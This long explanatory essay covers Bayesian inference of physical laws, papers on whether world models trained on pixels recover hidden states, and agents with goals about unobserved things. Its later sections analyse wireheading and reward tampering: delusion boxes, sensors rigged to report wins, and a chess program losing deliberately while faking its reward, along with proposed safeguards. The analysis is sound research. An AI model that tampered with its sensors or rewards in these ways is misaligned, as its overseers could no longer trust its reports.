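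After three frames, an ideal Bayesian with a simplicity prior might well put most of its weight on some toy world with peculiar laws and a short bridge. That weight would shift toward the true laws as the camera recorded more of the world. The true laws have to be specified only once, and they also cover rain, rainbows and the motion of the Moon, whereas the toy world needs a new patch for each. Suppose, for illustration, that the true laws and their bridge take eight million more bits to specify than the toy world, but each new kind of scene takes 50,000 fewer bits to describe with them. The two total descriptions would be equally long after 160 kinds of scene. Another thousand frames of the same apple would shift the weight much less than new kinds of scene would.

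### Five hundred bits behind

Suppose the observer has set aside the toy worlds and is left with Newton's theory and Einstein's, each connected to the pixels by the same bridge. If Einstein's theory takes 500 more bits to state, a simplicity prior makes it 2⁵⁰⁰ (about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰) times less probable. Relativity would be on the observer's list of hypotheses only because every hypothesis is on it, and as with the invisible spectator, even a century of watching apples fall wouldn't change the odds.

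If the gap were 5 bits instead, relativity would have odds of 1 to 32 against Newton, and "under direct consideration" would be a fair description. So if Yudkowsky's claim is about probability, it depends heavily on how much longer one theory is than the other, which people disagree about. Titotal and others think Newton's law is obviously shorter. Defenders of relativity reply that Einstein's field equations fit on one line, and that people who find Newton simpler are counting the bits needed to describe curved space but not those needed to describe flat space. They add that a simplicity prior depends on a program's length and not its running time, so it doesn't matter that relativity is much harder to compute.

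Both replies are fair, but they don't show that relativity would do well after three frames. Einstein had strong reasons to think that nothing travels faster than light, which is hard to reconcile with Newton's instantaneous gravity. To someone who knows this, relativity looks like a natural next step. An observer who has seen only an apple has no reason to suspect a speed limit, and Newton's theory doesn't need one, or curved space.

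Relativity can make up the 500 bits only from observations that the two theories predict differently. The classic example is Mercury's orbit, which turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts, according to Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026). (Titotal's figure of 38 is a slip that doesn't affect the argument.) If measurement errors follow a bell curve, a result that agrees with relativity and misses Newton's prediction by k standard deviations favours relativity by about 0.72k² bits. To make up 500 bits, k must be about 26, so astronomers would have to measure the 43 arcseconds with a standard error of about 1.6 arcseconds.

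That calculation leaves out a third hypothesis. Nineteenth-century astronomers proposed that an unseen planet, Vulcan, was pulling on Mercury. Describing an extra planet's mass and orbit might take 60 bits, so with these figures Newton plus Vulcan would be far more probable than relativity until searches for the planet had failed. According to The Decoder, Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind makes a similar point about AI. He argues that a system that learns only by reducing its prediction errors would have added the planet rather than revised its theory of space and time.

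Vulcan could not explain why starlight bends near the Sun. Relativity predicts a deflection of 1.75 arcseconds, twice the Newtonian estimate. Arthur Eddington, Frank Dyson and their colleagues tested this prediction during a 1919 eclipse, and later observations with better instruments have confirmed it many times. The webcam footage of the apple contains none of this evidence.

### A library from 1911

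Einstein began with abstract principles, such as the equivalence of gravity and acceleration, rather than with Mercury's orbit. He found a theory that satisfied them and only then looked for evidence, as *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) stresses. This is the best historical support for Yudkowsky's view, because it shows that a reasoner can take a theory seriously before any observation favours it over its rival.

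At a conference in New Delhi in 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed testing whether a machine could do the same. According to El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026), the machine would receive all human knowledge up to 1911 and nothing later, and would pass if it discovered general relativity, which Einstein reached in 1915. Hassabis expects a system to succeed within the next decade.

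Developers have begun to build language models with historical cut-offs in their training data. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a small one with 3.29 billion parameters, trained on 22 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text from before 1900 and then on physics texts. *Introducing talkie* describes a larger one, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Its developers have raised Hassabis's question, as Simon Willison's weblog notes, but their model can't be used to answer it, because people had been writing about general relativity for fifteen years by 1931. A test also has to exclude all later knowledge from the training data, and an earlier cut-off leaves less text to learn from.

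Passing such a test would be remarkable, but it would be little evidence that the laws of physics could be inferred from three frames of a falling apple. The frames don't include the work of the generations who isolated the variables, built the instruments and invented concepts such as mass and temperature. A library from 1911 does. It contains Mercury's orbit, Cavendish's measurement, Maxwell's equations, Riemann's geometry, special relativity, and even Einstein's own 1907 and 1911 papers on the equivalence of gravity and acceleration.

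Failing the test would point to a problem with the search for hypotheses rather than a lack of evidence, since Einstein succeeded with much the same library. Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that current language models have this problem because they lack a way to generate new explanatory hypotheses, though they are good at finding patterns and getting better at formal proof. An ideal Bayesian never has this problem, so if it can't tell Newton's theory from Einstein's after watching an apple fall, the film must lack the evidence.

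Shalyt and colleagues suggest another test, closer to the webcam example, in which AI systems try to invent simple theories of artificial worlds with hidden laws. Because the testers would write the laws, they could calculate in advance whether a given film contained enough information to distinguish those laws from alternatives.

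## Do models trained on pixels recover the state behind them?

In a simulated world, researchers know the true state at every moment, so they can train a neural network on the rendered images alone and then check how much of that state it has recovered. If the network misses part of the state, the images may lack the information, in which case an ideal Bayesian would fail too, or the training may have failed to extract it. A longer video could supply missing information without making the network any better at extracting it.

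### A guarantee for bell curves

Klindt and colleagues proved in May 2026 that one training method, LeJEPA, must recover the latent variables of a certain kind of world. In that world the latent variables are independent, and each follows a standard bell curve. From one view to the next, every variable changes by the same rule,

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is fresh bell-curve noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between successive values. The noise exactly makes up for the pull towards zero, so the overall distribution never changes. An unknown and possibly very nonlinear process turns each state into an image.

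The network turns each image into a list of numbers, called its representation, with one number for each latent variable. Training doesn't require the network to reconstruct the image from these numbers. It brings the representations of successive images as close together as possible while keeping the numbers, across all images, distributed as independent standard bell curves. Without this constraint, the network could reduce the distance to zero by giving every image the same numbers.

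Because the condition fixes how widely the numbers spread, bringing successive representations closer together is the same as raising their correlation. Suppose there is one latent variable z, with ρ = 0.9. A network that outputs z gets a correlation of 0.9 between successive views. The square of z gets only 0.81, and a purely cubic feature gets 0.73. Any feature can be split into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, using what mathematicians call Hermite polynomials, and the part of degree d has a correlation of ρᵈ. If these parts make up shares w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on of the feature's variance, its correlation is

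w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

The shares add up to one, so the total is highest when the feature is entirely linear. If a fifth of the feature's variance is in the quadratic part, the total drops from 0.9 to 0.88.

The best representation is therefore a set of weighted sums of the true latent variables, and the bell-curve condition restricts the weights to a rotation or reflection. Independence alone would allow infinitely many nonlinear solutions, but the correlation over time penalises them all. A network can reach this optimum only if each image determines the full state, so the theorem is about extracting information already in the image.

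Klindt and colleagues also proved a converse. They considered all worlds with independent latent variables, an unchanging distribution and additive noise, and showed that only bell-curve latents come with this guarantee. The reason takes a few lines of calculus. If a variable has density p and constant random jitter, the features φ that keep their shape over time satisfy

φ″ + (log p)′ φ′ = −λφ

for some constant λ. Suppose the undistorted variable, φ = z, is one of them. Then φ″ is 0 and φ′ is 1, which leaves (log p)′ = −λz. So log p is a downward parabola, and p is a bell curve. For any other density, the most stable feature still rises steadily with the latent variable but stretches some parts of its range more than others. A stretched variable loses no information, but anyone who reads it with a straight ruler will get wrong values.

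This is consistent with independent component analysis, even though that method works for every distribution except the bell curve. Independent component analysis aims to find the individual variables, which is impossible with bell curves because they leave the rotation undetermined. LeJEPA only guarantees recovery up to a rotation, so it doesn't need to resolve that ambiguity.

### An arm that reaches for things

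Klindt and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data that met its assumptions. It recovered up to 2,048 latent variables with an R² (the share of variance explained by a linear fit) above 0.999. They then tried Reacher, a simulated arm, treating its two joint angles as its state. When they drew the angles from bell curves and rendered the arm in those positions, the network recovered the angles with an R² of 0.95.

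They also trained the network on 10,000 episodes of an arm controlled by a trained agent. The R² for predicting the representation from the true angles never rose above 0.5. Predicting the angles from the representation worked better, but unevenly. With training pairs eight frames apart, R² was about 0.8 for both joints. With successive frames, it was 0.71 for one joint and about zero for the other.

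The same software drew both sets of images, so the pixels showed the angles equally well each time, and the difference in results came from how the arm moved. An arm reaching for things spends most of its time in a few postures, its two joints move at different speeds, and an angle that passes a full turn starts again from zero. These trajectories break several of the theorem's assumptions at once, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the loss came from the missing bell curves.

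Klindt and colleagues concede that nobody can tell from observations alone whether the latent variables are normally distributed. They argue that many useful latent variables are sums of many small effects, which tends to produce a normal distribution. This argument is more convincing for the sway of an oak's crown in the wind than for the elbow angle of a robot picking up a cup.

Two later papers extend the theorem. One, by Zhang and colleagues (July 2026), adds actions and calculates how much harm it does when the actions hardly vary in a given state. Suppose an agent follows a fixed rule but adds random noise with variance σ² to its actions. A model can then have a small mean squared error δ on its training data but an error of δ/σ² when the actions have variance 1. If σ is 0.1, the second error is a hundred times the first.

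In October 2026 Zheng and colleagues showed how to remove the leftover rotation. The positions of the cup and the knife each affect a different set of pixels, while a blend of the two positions affects both sets. Their method searches for the rotation in which each variable affects as few pixels as possible. If no two variables affect exactly the same set, and the effects don't cancel, it finds each variable up to its sign and its place in the list. The first condition can fail in ordinary scenes. A variable's set includes every pixel it ever affects, so a cup and a knife that both move over the whole table might have identical sets.

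### High scores from a poor model

In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested three existing systems on very simple simulated tasks. DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct its images and predict rewards. TD-MPC2 learns to predict rewards without reconstructing images. LeWM, a relative of LeJEPA, learns only to predict its own next representation, and plans after training. The tasks were swinging up a pendulum, swinging up and balancing a pole on a moving cart, and moving a simulated arm to a target (Reacher).

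Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call a model faithful if it gives different states different representations and its predictions agree with the world. That is, if we encode the present state and let the model predict one step ahead, we should get the same representation as if we let the world take that step and then encoded the new state.

To test the second condition, they started each model at the beginning of an episode, gave it the actions that followed but no more images, and compared its predicted representations with those it formed from the real images. They call the R² between the two latent rollout consistency, and a faithful model scores 100% however far ahead it predicts. Representations could also be easy to predict because they were nearly the same for every state, so they trained separate decoders to read positions and velocities from them.

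The decoders read positions well, with errors mostly 0 to 7% as large as those of a decoder trained on shuffled answers. Velocity errors were 3 to 22% on the same measure, and were much larger for models trained on pixels than for models given the true state. On the cart and pole, all three systems' predictions from pixels drifted from the real motion within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds of simulated time.

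An agent could still do very well with such a model. One version of TD-MPC2 received single images of the cart and pole plus the true starting velocities. It earned a reward of 865, close to the 878 earned by a version that always received the full state, yet its consistency after 30 steps was 5%. LeWM's predictions from pixels scored 97% after ten steps, but it earned a reward of only 151, compared with 757 when it was given the true state. Swinging the pole up takes much longer than ten steps, so accurate short predictions weren't enough to plan it.

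TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 train on the reward, so they may learn shortcuts that work for one task, or store information about the future in the parts that choose actions. A low consistency score also doesn't show which part of a model caused it. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider planned with the exact simulator and corrupted only the encoder, small encoding errors grew over the rollout and consistency collapsed, though the reward could stay high.

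Two further experiments on the cart and pole come close to separating missing information from failed extraction. In the first, TD-MPC2 and LeWM received one frame at a time instead of three. The error in decoding velocity rose from about 10% to about 130%, which is higher than the error of the decoder trained on shuffled answers. No learner could have prevented this, because a single frame doesn't show how fast the pole is swinging. In the second, supplying the true velocities cut the error to between 1 and 2%. Some of the 10% error with three frames may also be due to missing information, since a small picture records small movements poorly.

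The second experiment used no pictures. The researchers passed the true state, including velocities, through layers of a reversible scrambling function. The input therefore always contained everything the model needed, and an ideal Bayesian would have found every version equally informative. LeWM solved the task with zero or one layer of scrambling, but failed with two or three.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present their results as counterexamples to the idea that successful control implies an accurate model. They don't claim that the results hold for all such systems, and they tested only simple worlds without randomness. But a method that can't accurately model a pole on a cart is unlikely to do better with something more complex, such as a tree.

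### Five laws of gravity

A model can also predict its data almost perfectly and still be of little use for other questions about the same world. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. The network received the coordinates of the sun and planets at regular intervals, so it didn't have to work them out from images. Its predictions of the planets' next positions had an R² above 0.9999.

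Vafa and colleagues then trained the network a little further on a new task, predicting the gravitational force on each planet. They reasoned that a network that had learned Newton's mechanics would need few examples, because a simple formula gives the force from the state. For our solar system they supplied 1% of the true forces, and the network predicted the rest poorly.

Vafa and colleagues repeated the test with 10,000 solar systems and used a formula-searching program to find the law behind the network's answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. The program found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. When they trained a simpler model on the true masses, positions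 and velocities, the program recovered Newton's law every time.

That comparison is not quite fair, because the network's data lacked information that the simpler model had. Doubling a planet's mass doubles the force on it but also makes it twice as hard to accelerate, so its orbit stays practically the same. The planet's mass would affect the orbits of the other planets, but the simulation left out the pulls between them. The coordinates therefore contain almost no information about a planet's own mass, and no learner could have worked out the full force from them.

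The missing masses can't explain the whole failure, though. Three successive positions are enough to calculate the planet's acceleration, which points towards the sun and weakens with the square of the distance, whatever the planet's mass. A network that had found this pattern but had to guess the masses should have produced forces of the wrong size that still followed an inverse-square law along each orbit.

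Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own set of numbers, random at first, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that, after training, the best linear prediction of a bin's location from its numbers had an R² of only 0.86. Points on a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud, which is a poor basis for calculating distances. They acknowledged that the network may have stored the locations in some nonlinear form, but they also showed that using fewer bins or more data makes the linear prediction much more accurate.

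Liu and colleagues then gave a network continuous coordinates and added noise to the past positions during training, so that it learned to cope with its own small errors. It now predicted orbits well, but it did so in the manner of Johannes Kepler, the astronomer who found that planets move in ellipses. It fitted an ellipse to all the past positions and continued the curve. It switched to a Newtonian method only when they also restricted it to the most recent positions. For a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give

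next position ≈ 2 × (present position) − (previous position) + a(Δt)²,

where a is the acceleration due to gravity. Two positions are enough to apply this rule but too few to fit an ellipse, and the restricted network developed an internal representation of the force.

Their test was easier than the original in that every orbit had a single planet and a sun of the same strength, so there were no unknown masses. In such a world, Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force predict the same positions, so no amount of orbital data can favour one over the other. The short window led the network to Newton's force by building in the assumption that the future depends only on the immediate past, much as a prior would. That assumption is true of Newtonian physics, but the network didn't learn it from the orbits.

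### What a single frame hides

*Identifiability Without Gaussianity* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026) argues that models trained on pixels can never recover variables such as mass, charge and internal temperature, which are "permanently invisible" to them. The planets' masses seem to support this sweeping claim. Dobrin and Chmiel work for ARYA Labs, which is developing a rival kind of world model with the laws of physics written in.

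Their proof is correct. If two different states produce the same image, a model that receives only that image must make the same prediction for both. If the next images differ, at least one prediction will be wrong. The 130% velocity error with single frames is a good example.

But the proof assumes that the model's input is a single image. It shows an error only when the two states lead to different next images, and in that case a model that remembers both the current image and the next one can tell the states apart. Using three frames instead of one removed most of the velocity error. Dobrin and Chmiel reply that a longer memory only postpones the problem, because a model that can't distinguish two states will carry the ambiguity forward. Their argument holds only for states that look alike throughout the history.

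They also say that such ambiguity is normal, since a process that turns many numbers into fewer must lose some of them. This applies to an oak, which has vastly more atoms than a frame has pixels, but not to Reacher, where the arm's posture is two angles and even a picture 64 pixels square contains over 12,000 colour values.

Whether a film reveals mass depends on what happens in it. Suppose two balls look identical, and one rolls at 1.5 metres a second into the other, which is at rest. The first bounces back at 0.5 metres a second and the second moves off at 1. Momentum is conserved, so the second ball must be twice as heavy as the first, although no single frame shows any difference between them. An observer who knows the other quantities in Einstein's formula for Brownian motion can also calculate a liquid's temperature from the jitter of a bead floating in it.

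Dobrin and Chmiel have a stronger case when they say that hidden variables can't be recovered without prior physical knowledge. From the collision, an observer can work out only the ratio of the masses, and only after learning that momentum is conserved. To get kilograms, the observer also has to know the mass of one of the balls. Dobrin and Chmiel's own system starts from the physical variables, so it recovers the state perfectly by construction and doesn't show how to get that state from pixels.

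No film of the block on its spring reveals the block's mass, so the claim is fully true in this case. But not knowing the mass doesn't make a network's predictions worse, because the light block and the heavy one always move the same way.

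## Can an agent pursue a goal about something it will never observe?

An agent can predict a film of the block on its spring without knowing the block's mass, but it needs to know the mass if it wants the block to be heavy. People have many goals about things they will never see. John Wentworth gives the example of paying someone to etch our names on a plaque and send it out of the solar system on a spacecraft. We would be unhappy if the engraver left our names off, but we might never find out.

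Decision theory allows such goals. A utility function assigns a number to each possible state of the world, and nothing in the definition requires anyone to learn which state came about. The agent chooses the action a with the highest expected utility,

EU(a) = Σ P(s | data, a) × u(s),

where the sum runs over all possible states s, including their latent parts. Suppose a careful engraver gets the names onto the plaque with probability 0.99, and a careless one, who charges $90 less, does so with probability 0.90. The careful engraver raises the probability by 0.09, so a customer who values the names at more than $1,000 should pay the extra. The customer can work this out before the launch without ever learning the result.

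An agent can also pursue a goal about a hidden state over a long series of choices. The standard model is a partially observable Markov decision process, which specifies how each action changes the hidden state and how likely each observation is in each state. If the agent knows these probabilities, it needs to remember only its posterior over the present state, because the past affects an action's expected utility only through that posterior. After each action, the agent can use Bayes' theorem to compute the next posterior from the present one, the action and the new observation.

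To choose between options, an agent only has to compare how they change utility, as Wentworth points out. It doesn't have to compute the utility of the whole world, which no real agent could do. If utility is a sum, u₁(X₁) + u₂(X₂) + …, and a decision affects only X₃, all the other terms are the same for every option and cancel. Wentworth values the happiness of a random person in Mumbai, but he doesn't have to estimate it, because his choices don't affect that person in any way he can predict. The shortcut works only when utility is a sum. It fails for a customer who wants the names on the plaque only if aliens will one day read them, because that customer also has to estimate the chance that they will.

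### A spacecraft that never answers

Suppose the spacecraft also carries a living plant and a radio receiver. Each day someone on Earth can send command A or command B. One waters the plant and the other does nothing, but nobody knows which is which. Nothing ever comes back from the spacecraft, so the two possible wirings are observationally equivalent. Kosoy (2019) uses an abstract version of this problem in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*.

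Anna gives a probability of 0.7 to the hypothesis that A waters the plant, and Ben gives it 0.3. Both assign a utility of 1 to each day with water and 0 to each day without it. For Anna, sending A has an expected utility of 0.7 and sending B has 0.3. For Ben, the figures are reversed. So Anna would send A every day and Ben would send B, even though they agree about everything they will ever see. They would never change their minds, because their posteriors depend permanently on their priors. Over a thousand days, one of them would water the plant every day and the other would never water it, though each expects to water it on 700 of them.

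Different priors don't always lead to different actions. If choosing A over B gains g₁ when A is the right command and loses g₂ when B is, then A is the better choice whenever its probability exceeds

g₂ / (g₁ + g₂).

With equal stakes the threshold is 0.5, and Anna and Ben are on opposite sides of it. But if command A delivers water worth three times as much when it works, the threshold falls to 0.25 and both send A.

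A compromise can also make the disagreement harmless. Suppose the plant survives if it gets water every other day, and Anna and Ben care only about its survival. Then they can alternate the commands, which keeps the plant alive under either wiring.

### What a look is worth

If Anna knew the wiring, she could water the plant every day, so her expected utility would rise from 0.7 to 1 a day. She should therefore be willing to give up as much as 0.3 a day for a surviving copy of the diagram, and so should Ben. Decision theorists call this gain the value of information: the expected utility of choosing after an observation minus the expected utility of choosing without it. The observations Anna and Ben can actually make have no value for this goal, because they don't change the probabilities of the two wirings.

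When an observation does change the probabilities, its value depends on whether it could also change the decision. In the example of the oak that may have rot in its trunk, the watcher's probability of rot starts at 0.1, rises to 0.25 if the foliage is thin, and falls to about 0.05 if it is full. Suppose a rotten oak will certainly fall and do $1,000 of damage, a sound one will stand, and felling the tree costs $200. Without looking, the watcher should leave the tree alone, at an expected cost of $100. If the foliage is thin, the expected cost of leaving the tree rises to $250, so felling it is better.

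For a thousand such oaks, felling the 240 with thin foliage costs $48,000. The other 40 rotten oaks, which have full foliage, fall and do $40,000 of damage. The total is $88,000, compared with $100,000 for leaving every tree alone, so checking the foliage is worth $12 per tree. A drill that revealed the rot with certainty would be worth $80 per tree, because the owner would fell only the hundred rotten trees.

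Now suppose felling costs $300. Leaving the tree is then cheaper even if its foliage is thin, so the watcher would leave it whatever the foliage looked like, and looking has no value. The foliage still carries the same 0.05 bits of information about rot, but the value of looking also depends on the agent's goals and options.

### The experience machine and the delusion box

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank. He thought most of us would refuse to plug in because we want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. People might also refuse because they are attached to the lives they already have, so their refusal isn't conclusive evidence about what they value. But the thought experiment illustrates the difference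 between a goal about the world and a goal about one's impression of it. *The Pointers Problem* makes the same distinction with the example of wanting other people to be happy rather than wanting them to look happy.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, connect Nozick's machine with two kinds of artificial agent. A reinforcement-learning agent tries to maximise a reward signal r that it receives, so it values an action at

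Σ P(s | a) P(r | s) × r,

summed over states and rewards. A utility agent values the action at Σ P(s | a) × u(s), which doesn't mention the signal. According to Everitt and Hutter, the first agent would enter the machine and the second would not. Similarly, a reinforcement-learning agent built to win at chess might tamper with its sensors so that they always report a win.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau formally modeled this kind of tampering. Everything the agent senses passes through a "delusion box", which the agent can program to replace its observations with any others. The box initially leaves observations unchanged. Ring and Orseau asked which of four ideal agents would reprogram it.

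The reinforcement-learning agent would make the box report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Suppose it assigns probability P to the box existing and expects an average reward of r̄ without using it. Trying the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most 1 − P(1 − r̄), which assumes the agent would get full reward in any world without a box. So the agent will use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), which is two-thirds if r̄ is 0.5.

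A goal-seeking agent, whose utility depends on observing a certain result as soon as possible, would also use the box whenever faking the result was quicker than achieving it. In Ring and Orseau's version, each step of delay halves the utility. If achieving the result takes ten steps and faking it takes three, the box is worth using even if there is only a 1 in 100 chance that it exists. A third agent, which seeks to predict its observations correctly, would have the box produce monotonous observations.

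Only the fourth, a knowledge-seeking agent, would avoid relying on the box. Its utility rises as its observations rule out more hypotheses about the world. The box can show the agent only what the agent has programmed it to show, so the agent learns nothing from it about the environment outside. Ring and Orseau argue for these results but do not fully prove them.

### Three lamps

Most goals aren't about gaining knowledge, so Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, looked for a more general way to keep agents from using the box. He was confident that his dogs were resting in the kitchen, though he could neither see nor hear them, and he cared about their happiness. He judged it using his model of the world, which he had built from past observations. A film on television changes what he sees, but he uses it to update his beliefs about a make-believe world. Hibbard therefore proposed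 that an agent should infer a model of its environment from its observations and actions, then compute utility from the state of that model.

He tested the idea on a small system that we can picture as three lamps. At each step, the second lamp copies the first lamp's previous state, and the third copies the second's previous state. The first lamp lights if exactly one of the other two was lit one step earlier, but one time in a hundred it does the opposite. The agent can see the first and third lamps but not the second. It has a switch, and its utility is 1 whenever the switch matches the second lamp. It also has a delusion box that can replace its view of the two visible lamps.

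The agent never sees whether it has succeeded. But once it has learned the rules, it knows that the second lamp repeats what the first did one step earlier, so it can match the second lamp every time by watching the first. If it covers its view with the box, it has to predict the lamps from memory. After about 70 steps, there is an even chance that the first lamp has broken the pattern at least once, and in the long run the agent's guesses are no better than coin tosses. Hibbard proves that this agent will not use the box, because doing so lowers expected utility.

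This argument depends on the occasional random slips. Hibbard notes that if the environment were deterministic, an agent with an accurate model could stop watching without losing anything, so it would have no reason to avoid the box or to use it. He also acknowledges that he shows his approach working in examples but doesn't prove it works for a broad class of agents.

The agent's model also has to be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. His goal is about the real state of his hair, but he is wrong about what he is holding.

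Everitt and Hutter point out that even a utility function over states of the world can directly favour self-delusion, because the agent's sensors are part of the world. For example, if the function gives the highest value to states in which a certain dial reads 10, the agent can maximise its utility by turning the dial by hand.

### Believing a sensor after tampering with it

It might seem that an agent whose goal is to believe that its names are on the plaque would simply order a forged photograph. But an ideal Bayesian that remembers ordering the forgery will not believe the photograph. As in the proof of Doob's theorem, it can't expect to revise its beliefs in a particular direction. For an action a, a latent fact X and the possible observations o,

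Σ P(o | a) × P(X | a, o) = P(X | a).

So as long as its memory and sensor model stay intact, such an agent can't expect to raise its estimate that X is true through an action that doesn't affect whether X is true. On average, it would choose the same actions to raise its estimate as to make X true.

A goal about the world and a goal about one's own estimate of it lead to different actions when the estimate ignores the tampering. This happens to the agents in Ring and Orseau's model that judge success by the box's output without considering who programmed it. Hibbard's agent computes utility from its actions as well as its observations, so it can take account of having covered its own view. A goal about one's own estimate remains dangerous for people and machines, because people forget things and a machine might be able to edit its own memory.

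Everitt and Hutter show how the problem can return in an agent that is still learning what to value. Suppose a chess program assigns probability 2/3 to the hypothesis that losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to the hypothesis that losing is worth +1. A neutral position is worth 0 under both. The program could lose on purpose while setting its reward sensor to report +1. If it then trusts the report, it will conclude that losing was good all along, since only the second hypothesis predicts a reward of +1 for losing. A program that counts this conclusion as success would expect a utility of 1 from losing, so it would prefer losing to a neutral position. Its mistake is to treat the sensor's report as evidence about the value of losing, even though it set that report itself.

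Everitt and Hutter's solution is to restrict the program's choices. Before acting, the program predicts the reward twice, once from what it expects the sensor to report and once from its current beliefs about what is valuable. It may act only if the two predictions agree. If it rigs the sensor, the first prediction gives +1 a probability of 1 and the second gives it 1/3, so the program may not choose that action. If it loses without tampering, its expected utility is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, which is worse than the neutral position. Everitt and Hutter compare the rule to looking in a fridge for milk, where deciding to look should not change your belief about whether there is any, but seeing it should.

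They prove that this rule removes the incentive to tamper, but only for an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and whose two predictions already agree when the sensor is working. A correct model of how tampering affects the sensor would probably solve the problem more directly, but they fear it would usually be too hard to specify.

### Learning about a reward nobody sees

Anna can choose the best action given her prior, but she can't learn to do better. Learning theorists measure this shortfall by regret, the difference between the agent's expected utility and that of an agent that knew the true environment from the start. In Kosoy's version of the problem, the two hypotheses are equally likely and each step counts for less than the one before. If each step counts nine-tenths as much as the last, an agent that knew the right action would expect a total utility of 9.5, while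 one that has to guess would expect 5.

An unseen reward can be replaced with its expected value given everything the agent has seen and done. Kosoy shows that this leaves the expected utility of every policy unchanged but can hide the agent's regret. In her example, the replacement reward is 0.5 whatever the agent does, so the agent appears to lose nothing by being ignorant.

To get guarantees about learning, Kosoy restricts what a goal can be about. She defines a state by the probabilities of all later observations, for every way the agent might act. If two descriptions of the world give the same probabilities, they count as one state and must have the same reward. The reward of a 50–50 mixture of two states must also be the average of their rewards. She proves that if such a reward function varies continuously with the state, there is an experiment whose average score equals the reward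 of the state in which it began. Conversely, any experiment that is sure to end and has scores within fixed limits defines a reward function of this kind.

The experiment may be expensive or destructive. Kosoy imagines an agent that wants to make paperclips inside a closed box, using levers on the outside. It can open a shutter to see what it has made, but this makes the machinery in the box go out of control and ruin the paperclips. The agent therefore has to learn from occasional looks and keep the shutter closed the rest of the time, when it can't see the paperclips.

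In another of Kosoy's examples, a robot has to sort gold and silver balls by weight. It can see each ball's metal but doesn't know which metal is heavier, so it sees the whole state but not the reward. It could find out with a few experiments on the balls. For problems of this type, Kosoy proves that the average regret per step approaches zero as the agent plans further ahead, provided that no mistake is irreversible and the experiments don't take too long on average. Lengthening the planning horizon from a thousand steps to a million reduces her bound on this regret by a factor of about eight.

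This guarantee doesn't cover some goals people have. Anna's goal for the plant is one of them, because it gives different values to situations that no action of hers could tell apart. Kosoy compares such goals to caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence makes no difference to anything anyone can observe. This treats goals much as the positivists in Reichenbach's cube treated statements about birds. The comparison to the monster seems unfair to Anna, because her plant is an ordinary physical object that happens to be out of reach.

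Kosoy herself raises a similar difficulty about death. A robot bodyguard might have good reason to block a bullet with its own body, though this would destroy it. If death means receiving the same blank observation for ever, all situations after the robot's death count as one state, and their reward can't depend on whether the person survived. Allowing rewards that nobody can observe would avoid this problem, but it would give up the guarantees about learning. Kosoy prefers to let the agent consult an adviser who knows which irreversible actions are worth taking, though she leaves the proofs for later work.

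Other researchers have studied rewards that an agent can see only some of the time. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a model in which a separate process, the monitor, determines whether the agent sees its reward. As *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) explains, earlier work on active reinforcement learning had assumed that the agent could always see the reward by accepting a penalty. With a monitor, the agent may first have to press a button, carry a special item or go to a place with measuring instruments.

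This can defeat a popular exploration method called optimism, in which an agent assumes that anything it hasn't tried enough is very good and lowers its estimate if the results are disappointing. Suppose a robot believes that watering a field gives a reward of 10, when the reward is actually 0, and that it can see the result only if it first presses a button, which gives a reward of −1. Watering without pressing the button looks better, so the robot does that every day and never sees the result that would correct its belief. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) identifies this problem and proposes a different exploration method. An ideal Bayesian would avoid the problem by weighing the button's penalty against the value of the information.

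*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls the problem "hopeless" if the monitor never reveals any rewards. That is true for an agent that must learn from the rewards themselves what is worth doing. Hibbard's agent never receives a reward signal either, but it knows that its utility depends on the second lamp, and it can infer that lamp's state from the first. Anna also knows what her utility depends on, but without evidence about the wiring she can only keep sending A.

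## What does a goal about an inferred object refer to when world models differ?

Anna and Ben disagree about the wiring on the spacecraft, but both their world models contain the plant. Suppose instead that a villager wants the ghost of her great-grandfather to be at peace. In her model the ghost bangs the shutters when he is angry, so she infers his mood from the noise. A visitor who doesn't believe in ghosts wants to help her. The visitor's model contains wind, hinges and latches, and predicts the banging at least as well as hers. But it has no variable for the ghost's mood, so it isn't clear what the visitor should try to bring about.

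*The Pointers Problem* uses the happiness of ghosts to show why it is hard to say what such goals refer to. People had values long before anyone knew about quantum fields, so the inputs to those values can't be complete descriptions of the world's particles. They seem to be things in people's models, such as trees, relatives and ghosts. Yet a villager who cares about her great-grandfather's ghost wants him to be at peace, not just to believe that he is. Someone trying to help her will make bad predictions if they adopt her model, but her goal may have no meaning in a better one.

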